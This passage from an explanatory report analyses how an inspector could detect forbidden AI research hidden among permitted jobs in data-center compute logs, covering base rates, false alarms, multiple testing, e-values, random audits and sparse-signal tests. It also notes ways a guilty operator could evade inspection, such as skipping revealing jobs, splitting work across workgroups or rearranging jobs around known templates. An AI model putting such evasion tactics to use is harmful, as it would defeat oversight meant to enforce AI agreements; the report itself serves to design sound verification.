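The team with the permitted aim could have used standard settings, so the sweep adds 40 GPU-hours to its total. The sweep saves the team with the forbidden aim 40 GPU-hours by preventing some failed larger runs. With *β* set at 0.05 per GPU-hour, *β*Δ is 2 for the permitted aim and −2 for the forbidden one, so the probability of running the sweep is 12% for the first team and 88% for the second. Before rounding, the ratio of these probabilities is exp(2), a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 in favour of the forbidden aim. At the base rate of one in 500, that raises the probability of a restricted project from 0.2% to about 1.5%.

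The ratio depends heavily on *β*, which *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes as a setting that the observer adjusts to how efficient the agent seems. For the same sweep, the ratio is only 1.5 with *β* at 0.01 and 55 with *β* at 0.1. A rich laboratory with idle chips has little reason to save 40 GPU-hours, so the lower ratio may be more accurate. A team that knows about the inspector may also skip the sweep to remove the evidence, since this would use only 40 more GPU-hours, or five hours on a server with eight chips.

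Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their formula is an approximation, because it uses only the most efficient plan of each type and doesn't account for how many such plans there are. If an innocent team has four equally efficient ways to do its work and one of them includes the sweep, the formula gives the sweep a probability of 50%, when 25% would be more sensible. The method also assumes that every action has a known result, which is reasonable for a delivery truck but not for researchers, who run experiments because they don't know what will happen.

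The program did well in simulated computer intrusions, where it had to identify a hacker's goal from an average of 15 possibilities. After a tenth of the hacker's actions, it always ranked the right goal first, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for that place. After half the actions, it always ranked the right goal first with no ties. But the simulated hacker took one of the most efficient routes and made no attempt to hide. In another example, somebody wandered across a grid towards one of six destinations. The program first rated three wrong destinations most likely, and later two wrong ones, and it identified the right one only after 11 steps.

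*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses a model of this kind to make plans easier for an observer to interpret. An honest operator could similarly make its permitted aim obvious by choosing a slightly less efficient order of jobs.

### Explanations missing from the list

The ratio of 7.4 assumes that every innocent workgroup is adapting a model to company documents. Suppose some are instead building small models for phones, and the sweep saves them 40 GPU-hours too. If a quarter of innocent workgroups are doing this, the probability of seeing the sweep in an innocent workgroup rises from 12% to 31%, and the ratio falls to 2.8. If half are, the ratio falls to 1.8. The inspector could not tell from the formula that an explanation was missing, because the program divides all the probability among the goals on its list.

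Intelligence analysts have a well-known method for this problem, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a former intelligence officer, invented it, and *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes his work as still widely influential. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks how well each item fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however well it fits the suspected one. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks how far that choice depends on a few items, and notes what future evidence would change it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends that people with different perspectives draw up the list of explanations together, because most people are poor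 at thinking of all the possibilities and an analyst can't choose one that isn't listed.

The evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses helps is weak. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 British intelligence analysts were randomly assigned to half a day of training in the method or none. Each analyst then judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and the size of each tribe. The most probable tribe was chosen by 36% of the trained analysts and 33% of the untrained ones, which is no real difference.

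The training did have some effect. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained ones. But only three trained analysts used the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 untrained ones. Heuer's method has no step for base rates, so an inspector who followed it could easily forget that restricted projects are rare. The trained analysts were also less consistent, and nine of them reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

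Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Participants were also given all four explanations, so the experiment couldn't test whether the method helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which is what an inspector needs most. Dhami and colleagues found only a few earlier studies, all with small samples. In one study of 24 people, the method reduced novices' bias towards the explanation they initially favoured, but didn't do so for experienced analysts. A reasonable compromise would be to keep Heuer's list of explanations and replace his count of contrary evidence with likelihood ratios and a base rate.

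The inspector could ask people who do permitted research to add to the list of innocent explanations, and the operator should be able to add to it too. A guilty operator might invent an explanation that fits every job, so each explanation also needs to be weighted by how common it is. If only one innocent workgroup in 1,000 builds phone models, adding that possibility barely changes the ratio, which stays at about 7.3. The operator would then need to offer evidence that this workgroup is the rare exception, such as a phone model or a research plan registered before the sweep.

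### Jobs that serve both aims

Some jobs are equally useful for either aim. Suppose that removing duplicates from a collection of text saves 30 GPU-hours of later training, whether the team is adapting a model or developing a new method. Δ is −30 in both cases, so the job's likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and even 400 such jobs provide no evidence of which aim the team has. The jobs with a ratio of 1.02 are better evidence because their ratios could add up if the jobs were independent.

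In one of Ramírez and Geffner's tests, their program had to infer whether someone in a kitchen was making breakfast, lunch or dinner from only the objects the person took and the appliances they used. When the program was given a tenth of these actions, an average of 1.25 meals tied as the most likely. When it was given all of them, the average was 1.47. Someone who takes out bread and a plate could be making any of the three meals, and seeing them take out a knife as well may not narrow it down.

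A long list of jobs that are all consistent with a restricted project may be just as consistent with an innocent one, so it would be more useful for an inspector to work out where the two projects would diverge. For example, a team adapting a model can stop once it works on the company's documents, while a team developing a general training method eventually has to try it on other data and at larger sizes. If the project hasn't reached that stage, the inspector will need evidence from outside the job records, such as the team's research notes or an interview with the person who chose the jobs.

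## How false alarms grow with the volume of logs

A test that rarely flags an innocent workgroup will still produce many of these false alarms if the inspector uses it often enough. The inspector in the running example would test hundreds of workgroups, search thousands of jobs for suspicious combinations, and start again the next month. All three add false alarms, but searching for combinations adds them far faster than the other two.

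### Testing more workgroups

Suppose a test flags 1% of innocent workgroups each month. Among 500 innocent workgroups, it will raise about five false alarms a month, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Among 5,000, it will raise about 50. The false-positive rate is still 1%, but the inspector has ten times as many innocent workgroups to investigate.

How much this matters depends on how many real projects the test finds:

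false alarms per true alarm = (1 − *b*) × *f* / (*b* × *d*)

The number of false alarms for each true one is *f*(1 − *b*)/(*db*), where *b* is the base rate, *f* is the false-positive rate and *d* is the detection rate. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a base rate of one in 500 and a detection rate of 80%, there are about six false alarms for each true one. If only one workgroup in 10,000 runs a restricted project and a test with the same false-positive rate detects 75% of them, there are about 133. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lower base rate, because the two tests are almost equally good, with likelihood ratios of 80 and 75.

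Growth in the logs can lower the base rate. If a data center expands from 500 workgroups to 5,000 because more customers want ordinary AI services, and it still contains only one restricted project, the number of false alarms per true alarm rises from six to about 62.

Testing records one at a time is even worse. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per record, an innocent workgroup's 2,000 records would produce two false flags on average. If the errors are independent, 86% of innocent workgroups would have at least one. To bring that down to 1%, the inspector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 200,000 per record.

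Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer intrusions. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions but kept the false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

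Axelsson also considered the person who has to respond to the alarms. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more logs and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

He then compared his requirement with published test results. Detectors that looked for anything unusual raised false alarms at least ten times too often. The best detectors that looked for signs specified in advance came close to meeting the requirement, but they caught far fewer attacks of kinds their designers hadn't seen. These results are more than 25 years old, so the rates researchers measured in 2026 are a better guide to current detectors. The arithmetic still holds, and it is a good reason for the inspector to combine each workgroup's records into one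 test instead of running a million separate ones.

### The argument over mining data for terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials considered searching large databases for signs of another planned attack. Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this would fail. They pointed out that companies can learn to detect credit card fraud from thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are rare and each is planned differently. They also cited a calculation that a 99% accurate test would flag some 3 million people out of nearly 300 million.

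Their best example is a search that the owner of a data company ran shortly after the attacks. He looked for people in America with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including their ethnicity and religion. He eventually produced a list of 1,200 people, which included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper object that more than 99% of the list was wrong, even though the hijackers and their methods were already known when he ran the search.

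This objection is fair if the list is treated as findings, but less fair if it is used as leads. Five hijackers in 1,200 people is about 66,000 times the share of hijackers in the whole population. Hindsight probably accounts for much of that difference, but a list made in advance could still help investigators decide where to look first, even if 99% of its entries were wrong.

In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, presented to a US Senate committee, Taipale (2007) accepted that a single test for terrorists would produce mostly false positives, even if it were 99.9% accurate, because terrorists are so rare. But he said that real systems screen in stages, passing on only the people flagged at each stage, and follow links from confirmed suspects to find people whom an earlier stage missed. He also argued that investigators could learn from more common activities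 that precede attacks, such as identity theft and money transfers, and from exercises in which experts plan an attack as terrorists would.

Screening in stages can greatly reduce false alarms if the tests make unrelated mistakes. A second test with a 1% false-positive rate would then cut the number of innocent people flagged from 3 million to 30,000, and a third would cut it to 300. But somebody who works abroad may have unusual travel, phone calls and bank transfers, and could fail all three tests for one innocent reason. Taipale cited promising early research on model systems, but acknowledged that real ones needed further study. An inspector's second stage should therefore use a different kind of evidence from the first, such as research notes if the first stage used job records.

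The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects and follow their connections. In 2001, investigators would have started with two future hijackers whom the authorities were already looking for. Several of the hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards. Taipale also wanted to follow such connections, and said that a match should only prompt further investigation.

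The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) similarly concluded that searching for anomalies, without a well-defined idea of what a threatening pattern looks like, would mostly find harmless activity and exhaust the investigators, but that searching for patterns analysts had specified beforehand might be useful. The council also warned that linking records from several databases creates errors even when each database is good, and said that nobody should be arrested or searched because of a data-mining result alone.

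An inspector of AI research has an easier problem in one respect, because the running example's target is 200 times more common than the one in Taipale's example. Taipale assumed 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, or one in 100,000, while the running example has one project in 500 workgroups. But the inspector has even fewer past cases to learn from, because there has never been a violation.

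### Searching through combinations of jobs

So far the inspector has run one test on each workgroup. If the inspector instead searches a workgroup's records for the most suspicious combination of jobs, every combination is in effect another test.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, gives a simple example of how such a search can mislead. If 1,000 events fall on random days of the year, the chance that a particular day has eight or more is under 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is over 93%. Someone who notices the busiest day and then calculates how unlikely its count was for that day alone will mistake chance for something that needs explaining.

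The number of possible combinations of one workgroup's 2,000 jobs grows extremely quickly as each combination includes more jobs. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical pattern that only one in a billion innocent combinations would match.

| Jobs in the combination | Number of combinations | Innocent matches expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1.3 billion | 1.3 |
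| 4 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | about 660 |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | about 265,000 |

If the workgroup runs twice as many jobs, the number of pairs goes up fourfold and the number of sets of five goes up 32-fold. Searching for a project that somebody has split across workgroups means checking even more combinations, since the full log of a million jobs contains about 8 × 10²⁷ sets of five.

A suspicious set that the inspector finds by searching needs a much higher likelihood ratio than one picked in advance. Innocent jobs reach a ratio of *L* or more with a probability of at most 1/*L*, because otherwise the jobs of restricted projects would have to reach it more than 100% of the time. A ratio of a million is therefore very strong evidence about five jobs that the inspector picked in advance. But among 2.7 × 10¹⁴ innocent sets, as many as 265 million could be expected to have a ratio that high. A set found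 by searching needs a ratio of about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ just to offset the search, and the inspector would then have no more reason for suspicion than before.

That figure is a worst case, because many of the sets are nearly the same. If 100 scripts launched all 2,000 jobs, and jobs from one script are interchangeable, there are only about 75 million different sets of five scripts. Requiring one job of each kind on the template still leaves about 10¹³ possible sets if there are 400 jobs of each kind.

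Links between jobs help much more. Suppose two later jobs read each job's output, and the inspector considers only chains in which each job read a file that the previous job wrote. There are about 32,000 such chains of five jobs, so the penalty falls by a factor of about 8 billion.

The inspector's choices can add false alarms without anyone noticing. An inspector who tries ten cut-offs for linking jobs, and reports any cluster that looks suspicious under at least one of them, may have up to ten times as many false alarms as with a single cut-off. Reporting only clusters that look suspicious under all ten would not increase the number.

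### The case of Lucia de Berk

A Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murder in 2003, partly because of a coincidence whose probability investigators calculated after noticing it. At a children's hospital in The Hague, all eight incidents (deaths or resuscitations) recorded in the period had happened during her shifts. Investigators then examined two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked earlier. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the figures that the court's expert used.

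| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |

The expert, a law psychologist named Henk Elffers, calculated a p-value for each of the three wards. This was the probability that a nurse would be present at that many incidents or more if incidents were spread across shifts at random. He multiplied the three p-values and got 1 in 342 million.

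The children's hospital had come under examination because of the coincidence itself, so Elffers first multiplied that ward's probability by 27, the number of nurses who worked there. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), two of whom were expert witnesses for the defence, call this choice arbitrary in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*. They compare it to a lottery. After John Smith wins, one can calculate the chance that he, somebody in his street or somebody in his city would win, and nothing in the data determines which to use. Elffers could equally have multiplied by the number of nurses in the hospital or in the Netherlands. An inspector likewise has to choose whether to count the workgroups in one data center or all the workgroups under the agreement.

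Multiplying the three p-values was a mistake. A nurse with an ordinary record at 20 hospitals, and a p-value of one half at each, would get a combined figure of about 1 in a million. Fisher's method corrects for this. For three p-values with a product of *k*, the combined p-value is *k*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2), where *L* is −ln *k*. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, say that this method would have given 1 in 1,000 on Elffers' own data and assumptions. That figure seems to be wrong, since putting his product of 1 in 342 million into the formula gives about 1 in 1.6 million.

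Elffers' assumption that all nurses are alike made a far bigger difference. Some nurses call a doctor sooner than others, and some work more of the shifts on which patients tend to die. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let the incident rate vary between nurses and got a probability of 1 in 49.

| Calculation | Probability for an innocent nurse |
|---|---|
| Elffers' figure for the court | 1 in 342 million |
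| All three wards treated as one | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Elffers' p-values combined by Fisher's method | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Red Cross Hospital only, wards treated as one | 1 in 260 |
| All three wards, with rates that vary between nurses | 1 in 49 |
| Red Cross Hospital only, wards kept separate | 1 in 45 |

The figure of 1 in 49 also depends on the model's assumption that, if two nurses are picked at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the other's rate of incidents. The model's inventors call this variation modest, but they had no measurements of the real variation among nurses. Their calculation shows that the original figure was unreliable, but it doesn't establish a correct one. Green and colleagues say the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25.

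The probability that de Berk was innocent depends on how rare murderous nurses are as well as on these numbers, just as the probability that a flag is correct depends on the base rate. Green and colleagues point out that there are so many medical workers that a coincidence with odds of 1 in 10 million is bound to happen to one of them somewhere.

The data were also poor, because people who already suspected de Berk had collected them. Investigators discarded incidents outside her shifts, and according to Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, several medical experts classed events as suspicious because she had been there. One incident attributed to her actually happened while she was on vacation. The records showed no incidents in the 887 shifts at the children's hospital that she didn't work. If the investigators had missed eight incidents in those shifts, the p-value for that ward would rise from 1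 in 9 million to 1 in 1,889.

An appeal court upheld de Berk's conviction in 2004 and said that statistical calculations had played no part in its verdict. But according to Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, the judges needed convincing proof of only one or two murders, and then treated the others as proven because it seemed very improbable that so many incidents would happen on her shifts by chance. She was acquitted at a retrial in 2010, after the toxicological evidence in the main case had been discredited.

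Differences between innocent workgroups could mislead an inspector just as badly. In the running example, an innocent workgroup runs an average of 400 suspicious-looking jobs out of 2,000. If every innocent workgroup's jobs had the same 20% chance of looking suspicious, only about 1 in 1,900 workgroups would reach 460. But if that chance varies between workgroups with a standard deviation of five percentage points, more than a quarter would. The inspector should therefore measure the false-positive rate on real innocent workgroups instead of deriving it from a formula that treats them as identical.

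### Looking again every month

False alarms accumulate as the test is repeated. Testing 500 workgroups every month at a 1% false-positive rate produces about 60 false alarms a year. If the monthly results are independent, an innocent workgroup has an 11% chance of being flagged at least once in a year and a 45% chance over five years.

The inspector might instead retest the whole log each month. False alarms then accumulate more slowly, because each test reuses the data from earlier ones. For a standard statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate, ten evenly spaced tests on growing data give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 40% for tests on ten separate sets of data. But the chance keeps rising with each test, and with no limit on the number of tests, a fixed threshold would eventually flag any innocent workgroup.

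An inspector who has checked a workgroup every month for three years, and then gets a result that would occur by chance in 1% of checks, may forget to account for the earlier checks and report the result as though there had been only one.

### Deciding what to search for in advance

A template limits the search to what the inspector thought of beforehand. Testing 20 templates against 500 workgroups each month takes 10,000 tests, which would produce about 100 false alarms at a 1% false-positive rate. That is too many, but the inspector can count the tests and set a stricter threshold to match. If an analyst improvises the search while reading the log, nobody can reliably count the tests or adjust the threshold for them.

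Templates miss what nobody anticipated, as the detectors in Axelsson's comparison missed new kinds of attack. This is a serious weakness when the inspector is looking for a new training method. The inspector could still look through the logs freely for ideas, provided that anything found this way counts only as a reason to write a new template and test it on other records.

Templates also lose their value if the inspector can quietly add one after seeing the data. Inspector and operator could prevent this by signing a search plan together. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) proposes a way to enforce such a plan. A classifier runs inside a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. The classifier never evaluates a query outside the plan, and any change to the plan requires new signatures from both sides.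 The proposal is meant to reassure an AI company's customers that safety monitoring won't turn into surveillance, but it would also give inspector and operator an agreed count of the tests.

An operator who signs the plan knows what the inspector will look for, and a guilty one could rearrange its jobs to avoid every template. It could also refuse to sign a new template when the inspector learns of a new kind of forbidden research. As a compromise, the inspector could give a sealed copy of the plan to a neutral body before receiving the logs. The operator would learn only how many tests there are, and could check afterwards that the inspector had kept to them.

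### Testing a suspicion on new records

Another remedy is to form a suspicion from one month's logs and test it on the next month's. The inspector can search January's records in any way, pick the most suspicious workgroup, and write down exactly what February's records should show if the suspicion is right. The inspector then runs a single test on February's records, with a 1% chance of a false alarm however many combinations were tried in January.

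Meester and colleagues similarly suggested discarding the children's hospital data that had raised the suspicion about de Berk and analysing only the Red Cross Hospital data. The result was 1 in 260 or 1 in 45, depending on whether they treated the two wards as one. Even this test was not independent of the suspicion, because investigators compiled the Red Cross data when she was already a suspect. An inspector could avoid that problem by having the classifier label February's jobs without information about which workgroup is under suspicion.

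Waiting for a second flag in February may miss a project that finishes in January or runs different kinds of jobs in February. Requiring a flag in both months also lowers the detection rate, from 80% to 64% if the months are independent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a similar choice in computer security and proposes policies based on waiting times as an alternative to responding to every signal or ignoring them all.

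Testing again on new records protects only against false alarms caused by chance. If January's test flags five innocent workgroups by chance, February's will probably flag none of them. But if three of the five look suspicious because they develop models for permitted customers, they will look just as suspicious in February. The second test would confirm that their work is unusual, but not that it is forbidden.

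### Setting a stricter threshold

The inspector can also require stronger evidence before raising each flag. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. Under this rule, an inspector who wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm among 500 workgroups must set each test's false-positive rate to 1 in 50,000.

A less strict rule controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the workgroups from smallest p-value to largest. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 10% with 500 workgroups, the inspector compares the smallest p-value with a limit of 0.1 × 1/500, the next with 0.1 × 2/500, and so on. The inspector then finds the last workgroup in the ranking whose p-value is at or below its limit, and flags it and every workgroup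 ranked before it.

This method is popular in genetics, where a study may test thousands of genes and find hundreds of real effects, so most of the limits are fairly generous. It helps an inspector much less, because if only one of the 500 workgroups has a restricted project, that workgroup's p-value will usually have to meet the strictest limit, 1 in 5,000.

The table shows how the detection rate falls as the test becomes stricter. These figures hold if the test gives each workgroup a score, the scores of innocent and guilty workgroups follow bell curves of equal width, and the test detects 80% of restricted projects at a 1% false-positive rate.

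| Rule | False-positive rate per workgroup | False alarms a month | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1 in 100 | 5 | 80% |
| False discovery rate of 10%, one real project | about 1 in 5,000 | 0.1 | 35% |
| At most a 1% chance of any false alarm | 1 in 50,000 | 0.01 | 17% |

The best rule depends on what happens after a flag. If the inspector will only ask the team a question, five false alarms a month may be acceptable in order to find most of the real projects. If a flag leads directly to an accusation, five is probably too many.

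### Tests that allow for repeated looks

A newer kind of test, based on a measure of evidence called an e-value, solves the problem of looking every month, which none of these thresholds does. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when the workgroup is innocent. It works like a one-dollar bet against innocence at fair odds. The gambler can't expect to make money if the workgroup is innocent, so a large profit is evidence of guilt.

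A likelihood ratio is an e-value if the inspector has the right probabilities for an innocent workgroup's records. The inspector can multiply the ratios from successive months, as long as each one takes account of the months before. Suppose a workgroup's monthly ratios are 3, 0.5, 4, 5 and 4. The running product is 3, 1.5, 6, 30 and 120. The chance that an innocent workgroup's product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the inspector checks. If the inspector flags each workgroup whose product reaches 100, 500 innocent workgroups would produce no more than about five false alarms in total, compared with 60 a year for the monthly test.

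E-values can also account for searching through many sets of jobs, because the average of several e-values is itself an e-value. An inspector who is unsure which five jobs form the project can average the ratios for all 2.7 × 10¹⁴ possible sets. A single set with a ratio of a million barely changes that average, so the average already includes the search penalty.

The main drawback is delay. A restricted project that produced a ratio of 3 every month would take five months to reach a threshold of 100. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm among all 500 workgroups to at most 1%, the threshold would have to be 50,000. The same project would take ten months to reach that, and many projects could be finished by then.

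The guarantee also fails if the inspector is wrong about how innocent workgroups behave. A permitted team whose normal work looks slightly suspicious could average a ratio above 1 every month, and the product of its ratios would eventually pass any threshold. The inspector could instead compare each team with its own past, but that would miss a restricted project already under way when the records began.

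## How small a project the logs can reveal

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but they also raise the size of the smallest project an inspector can find. That size also depends on how the inspector reads the log. Checking a random sample of records works very well if a single record can expose a breach, but very badly if the evidence is a pattern across many records.

### Random audits

Suppose that the agreement bans something an inspector can recognise from a single record, such as a training run above the computing limit. If a share *p* of the records show a breach and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

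1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If every check is clean, the inspector can be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*. So after 3,000 clean checks, the upper limit on the share of non-compliant records is 0.1%, whether the log holds a million or a billion. The last column of the table applies the formula to the running example, as if each of the project's 400 jobs broke the agreement on its own.

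| Random checks | Highest non-compliant share if all are clean | Chance of finding one of 400 bad records in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 98% |

About 7,500 checks, or less than 1% of the log, would give a 95% chance of catching the project. If the project ran 400 such jobs every month, a smaller audit of 1,000 checks a month would give a 99% chance of catching it within a year.

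The guarantee limits only the share of records that are non-compliant, and a small share can still be a large number of records. If a company that answers 17 billion requests a day checks 10,000 of them and finds no breaches, it can rule out a non-compliant share above 0.03%, but that still allows about 5 million non-compliant requests a day. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every breach. If half of them go unnoticed, 3,000 clean checks show only that at most 0.2% of the records are non-compliant.

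*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring scheme based on this kind of audit. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in their memory, and their owner would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training would have produced the saved copies. A large training run uses many chips, and sampling any one of them could reveal it. If a banned run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

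### Why sampling loses the connections

No single record reveals a restricted project made of permitted jobs, and a 1% sample of the log would contain only about four of the project's 400 jobs. To see that a filtering job supplied the text for a particular training run, the inspector needs both records. Each has a one in 100 chance of being in a 1% sample, so the chance that both are is one in 10,000. If the project's jobs have 400 direct links between them, the sample has at most a 4% chance of containing both jobs in even one link. The chance that it contains every job in a given chain of five is one in 10 billion. The inspector would have to read 71% of the log to have an even chance of seeing both records in a given pair.

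Sampling whole workgroups is better because it keeps the links within each one. Five of the 500 workgroups have 10,000 records between them, so reading them takes no more work than reading a 1% sample of the log. The five have only a 1% chance of including the project's workgroup, but if they do, the inspector gets all of the project's 400 jobs and the links between them. An inspector who picked five workgroups at random each month would have about a 6% chance of reaching the right one within six months, and one who picked 50 would have a 47% chance. This advantage disappears if the project is split between two workgroups, because a sample of five includes a given pair only about once in 12,500 samples.

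An inspector has little reason to sample records that software can easily read in full. Sampling is more useful for resource-intensive checks, such as rerunning a job to confirm that its description is true, because a single record can fail such a check on its own. The inspector could use a random audit to show that at most 0.1% of the descriptions are false, then have software search all of them for patterns.

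### The square-root rule

Even with the whole log, the inspector has to decide which records to add together. Suppose software gives each job a suspicion score. Innocent jobs' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the project's jobs score 0.5 higher on average. This difference is modest, since a typical project job would outscore 69% of innocent jobs, compared with 50% for a typical innocent job.

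If *K* of the *n* jobs in a group belong to the project, and each scores *d* standard deviations higher on average, the group's total rises by *Kd*. The total also varies by chance, but high and low scores partly cancel, so that variation grows only with the square root of *n*. The project therefore moves the total by

*Kd*/√*n*

standard deviations. The 400 jobs add 200 points. Chance moves the total for all 1,000,000 records by about 1,000 points, so the project moves it by only 0.2 standard deviations, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect it less than 2% of the time. In the project's own workgroup of 2,000 jobs, chance moves the total by only about 45 points, so the same 200 points are about 4.5 standard deviations.

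That result of 4.5 standard deviations narrowly survives the Bonferroni correction for testing 500 workgroups, which requires about 4.1 to keep the chance of any false alarm to 1%. Random variation would still keep the project below the threshold about 36% of the time. With only a random tenth of the workgroup's records, the result would fall to 1.4 standard deviations.

The inspector can compare groups of different sizes by dividing each group's total by the square root of its size. *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand, 2011) studies a test that does this for every candidate group and takes the largest result. This test is the standard way to look for disease outbreaks, where health officials don't know in advance which districts are affected.

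The smallest project an inspector can detect depends on how the jobs are grouped. The table shows how many jobs a project must contain for the inspector to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming that all of its jobs fall in one group and that the inspector accepts a 1% chance of any false alarm in the log.

| Records added together | Number of groups tested | Smallest visible project |
|---|---|---|
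| The whole log | 1 | about 6,300 jobs |
| A workgroup of 2,000 jobs | 500 | about 440 jobs |
| A linked cluster of 200 jobs | 5,000 | about 150 jobs |
| A cluster with only the project's jobs | about 8,000 | about 125 jobs |

Good links between jobs matter most when a team spreads its work out. If the 400 jobs were divided evenly among five workgroups, each workgroup's total would move by only 0.9 standard deviations. If links gathered all 400 into one cluster with no other jobs, that cluster's total would move by 10 standard deviations. If the cluster also included 1,600 unrelated jobs, its total would move by 4.5.

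These figures are optimistic because they are based on a signal of half a standard deviation, which is much stronger than the likelihood ratio of 1.02 in the earlier example. With that ratio, a restricted project would add about eight suspicious-looking jobs to a workgroup's usual 400, while chance alone moves the count by about 18.

The rule also treats innocent workgroups as identical apart from chance. If their true average scores vary with a standard deviation of just 0.05, the project's 4.5 falls to 1.8, far below the threshold. The same variation between clusters would reduce the result for a cluster of only the project's jobs from 10 to about 7, so accurate links also protect against this problem.

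### Signals that are rare and weak

If the inspector has no links and no useful workgroups, the project's jobs could be anywhere in the log. Adding up all the scores would miss them, and each may score too low to stand out alone. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies whether any test can find signals that are both rare and weak.

Their method develops an idea from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist runs 250 tests, finds that 11 are significant at the 5% level, and is proud of them until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the number of significant results:

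√*n* × (share significant − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the significance level, which is 5% in the story. The psychologist's results give −0.43, and Tukey suggested that 2 or more would be notable. Donoho and Jin's test, called higher criticism, calculates this figure at many significance levels and takes the largest. Taking the largest makes a high result more likely by chance, so the result has to reach about 4 for a false-positive rate of 1%.

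To describe what is possible, Donoho and Jin write the share of jobs with a signal as *n*^(−*β*) and the size of each job's shift as √(2*r* ln *n*). A higher *β* means rarer signals, and a higher *r* means stronger ones. As the log grows, detection becomes possible only if *r* is above a boundary:

- *β* − ½, if *β* is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − *β*))², if *β* is between ¾ and 1

Above the boundary, higher criticism makes almost no errors in a large enough log, even if the inspector doesn't know how rare or strong the signals are. Below it, no test does much better than guessing. Fisher's method fails throughout this range because it adds up evidence from all the records, and the signals are too few to noticeably change the total.

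For 400 jobs in 1,000,000, *β* is about 0.57 and the boundary is a shift of about 1.35 standard deviations per job. A test that used only the highest score would need a shift of about 1.8. Both figures apply as logs become extremely large, and Donoho and Jin acknowledge that tests near the boundary can need an enormous amount of data.

A million records are not enough to reveal a project that shifts its jobs' scores by 1.35. The best place to look is above a score of about twice the shift, or 2.7. Chance would put around 3,470 innocent jobs there, give or take 59, and the project would add only 35. In practice, the project would need a shift of about 2.5 to be detected, five times the shift that makes it visible in its own workgroup.

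### Knowing that something is there, but not which jobs

At a shift of 2.5, the inspector can tell that something is wrong but not which jobs are responsible. About 32 innocent jobs would score above 4 by chance, give or take six, and the project would add about 27. Finding 59 such jobs instead of 32 is good evidence that the log contains something unusual. But an inspector who flagged all 59 would be wrong about more than half of them and would miss 373 of the project's 400 jobs.

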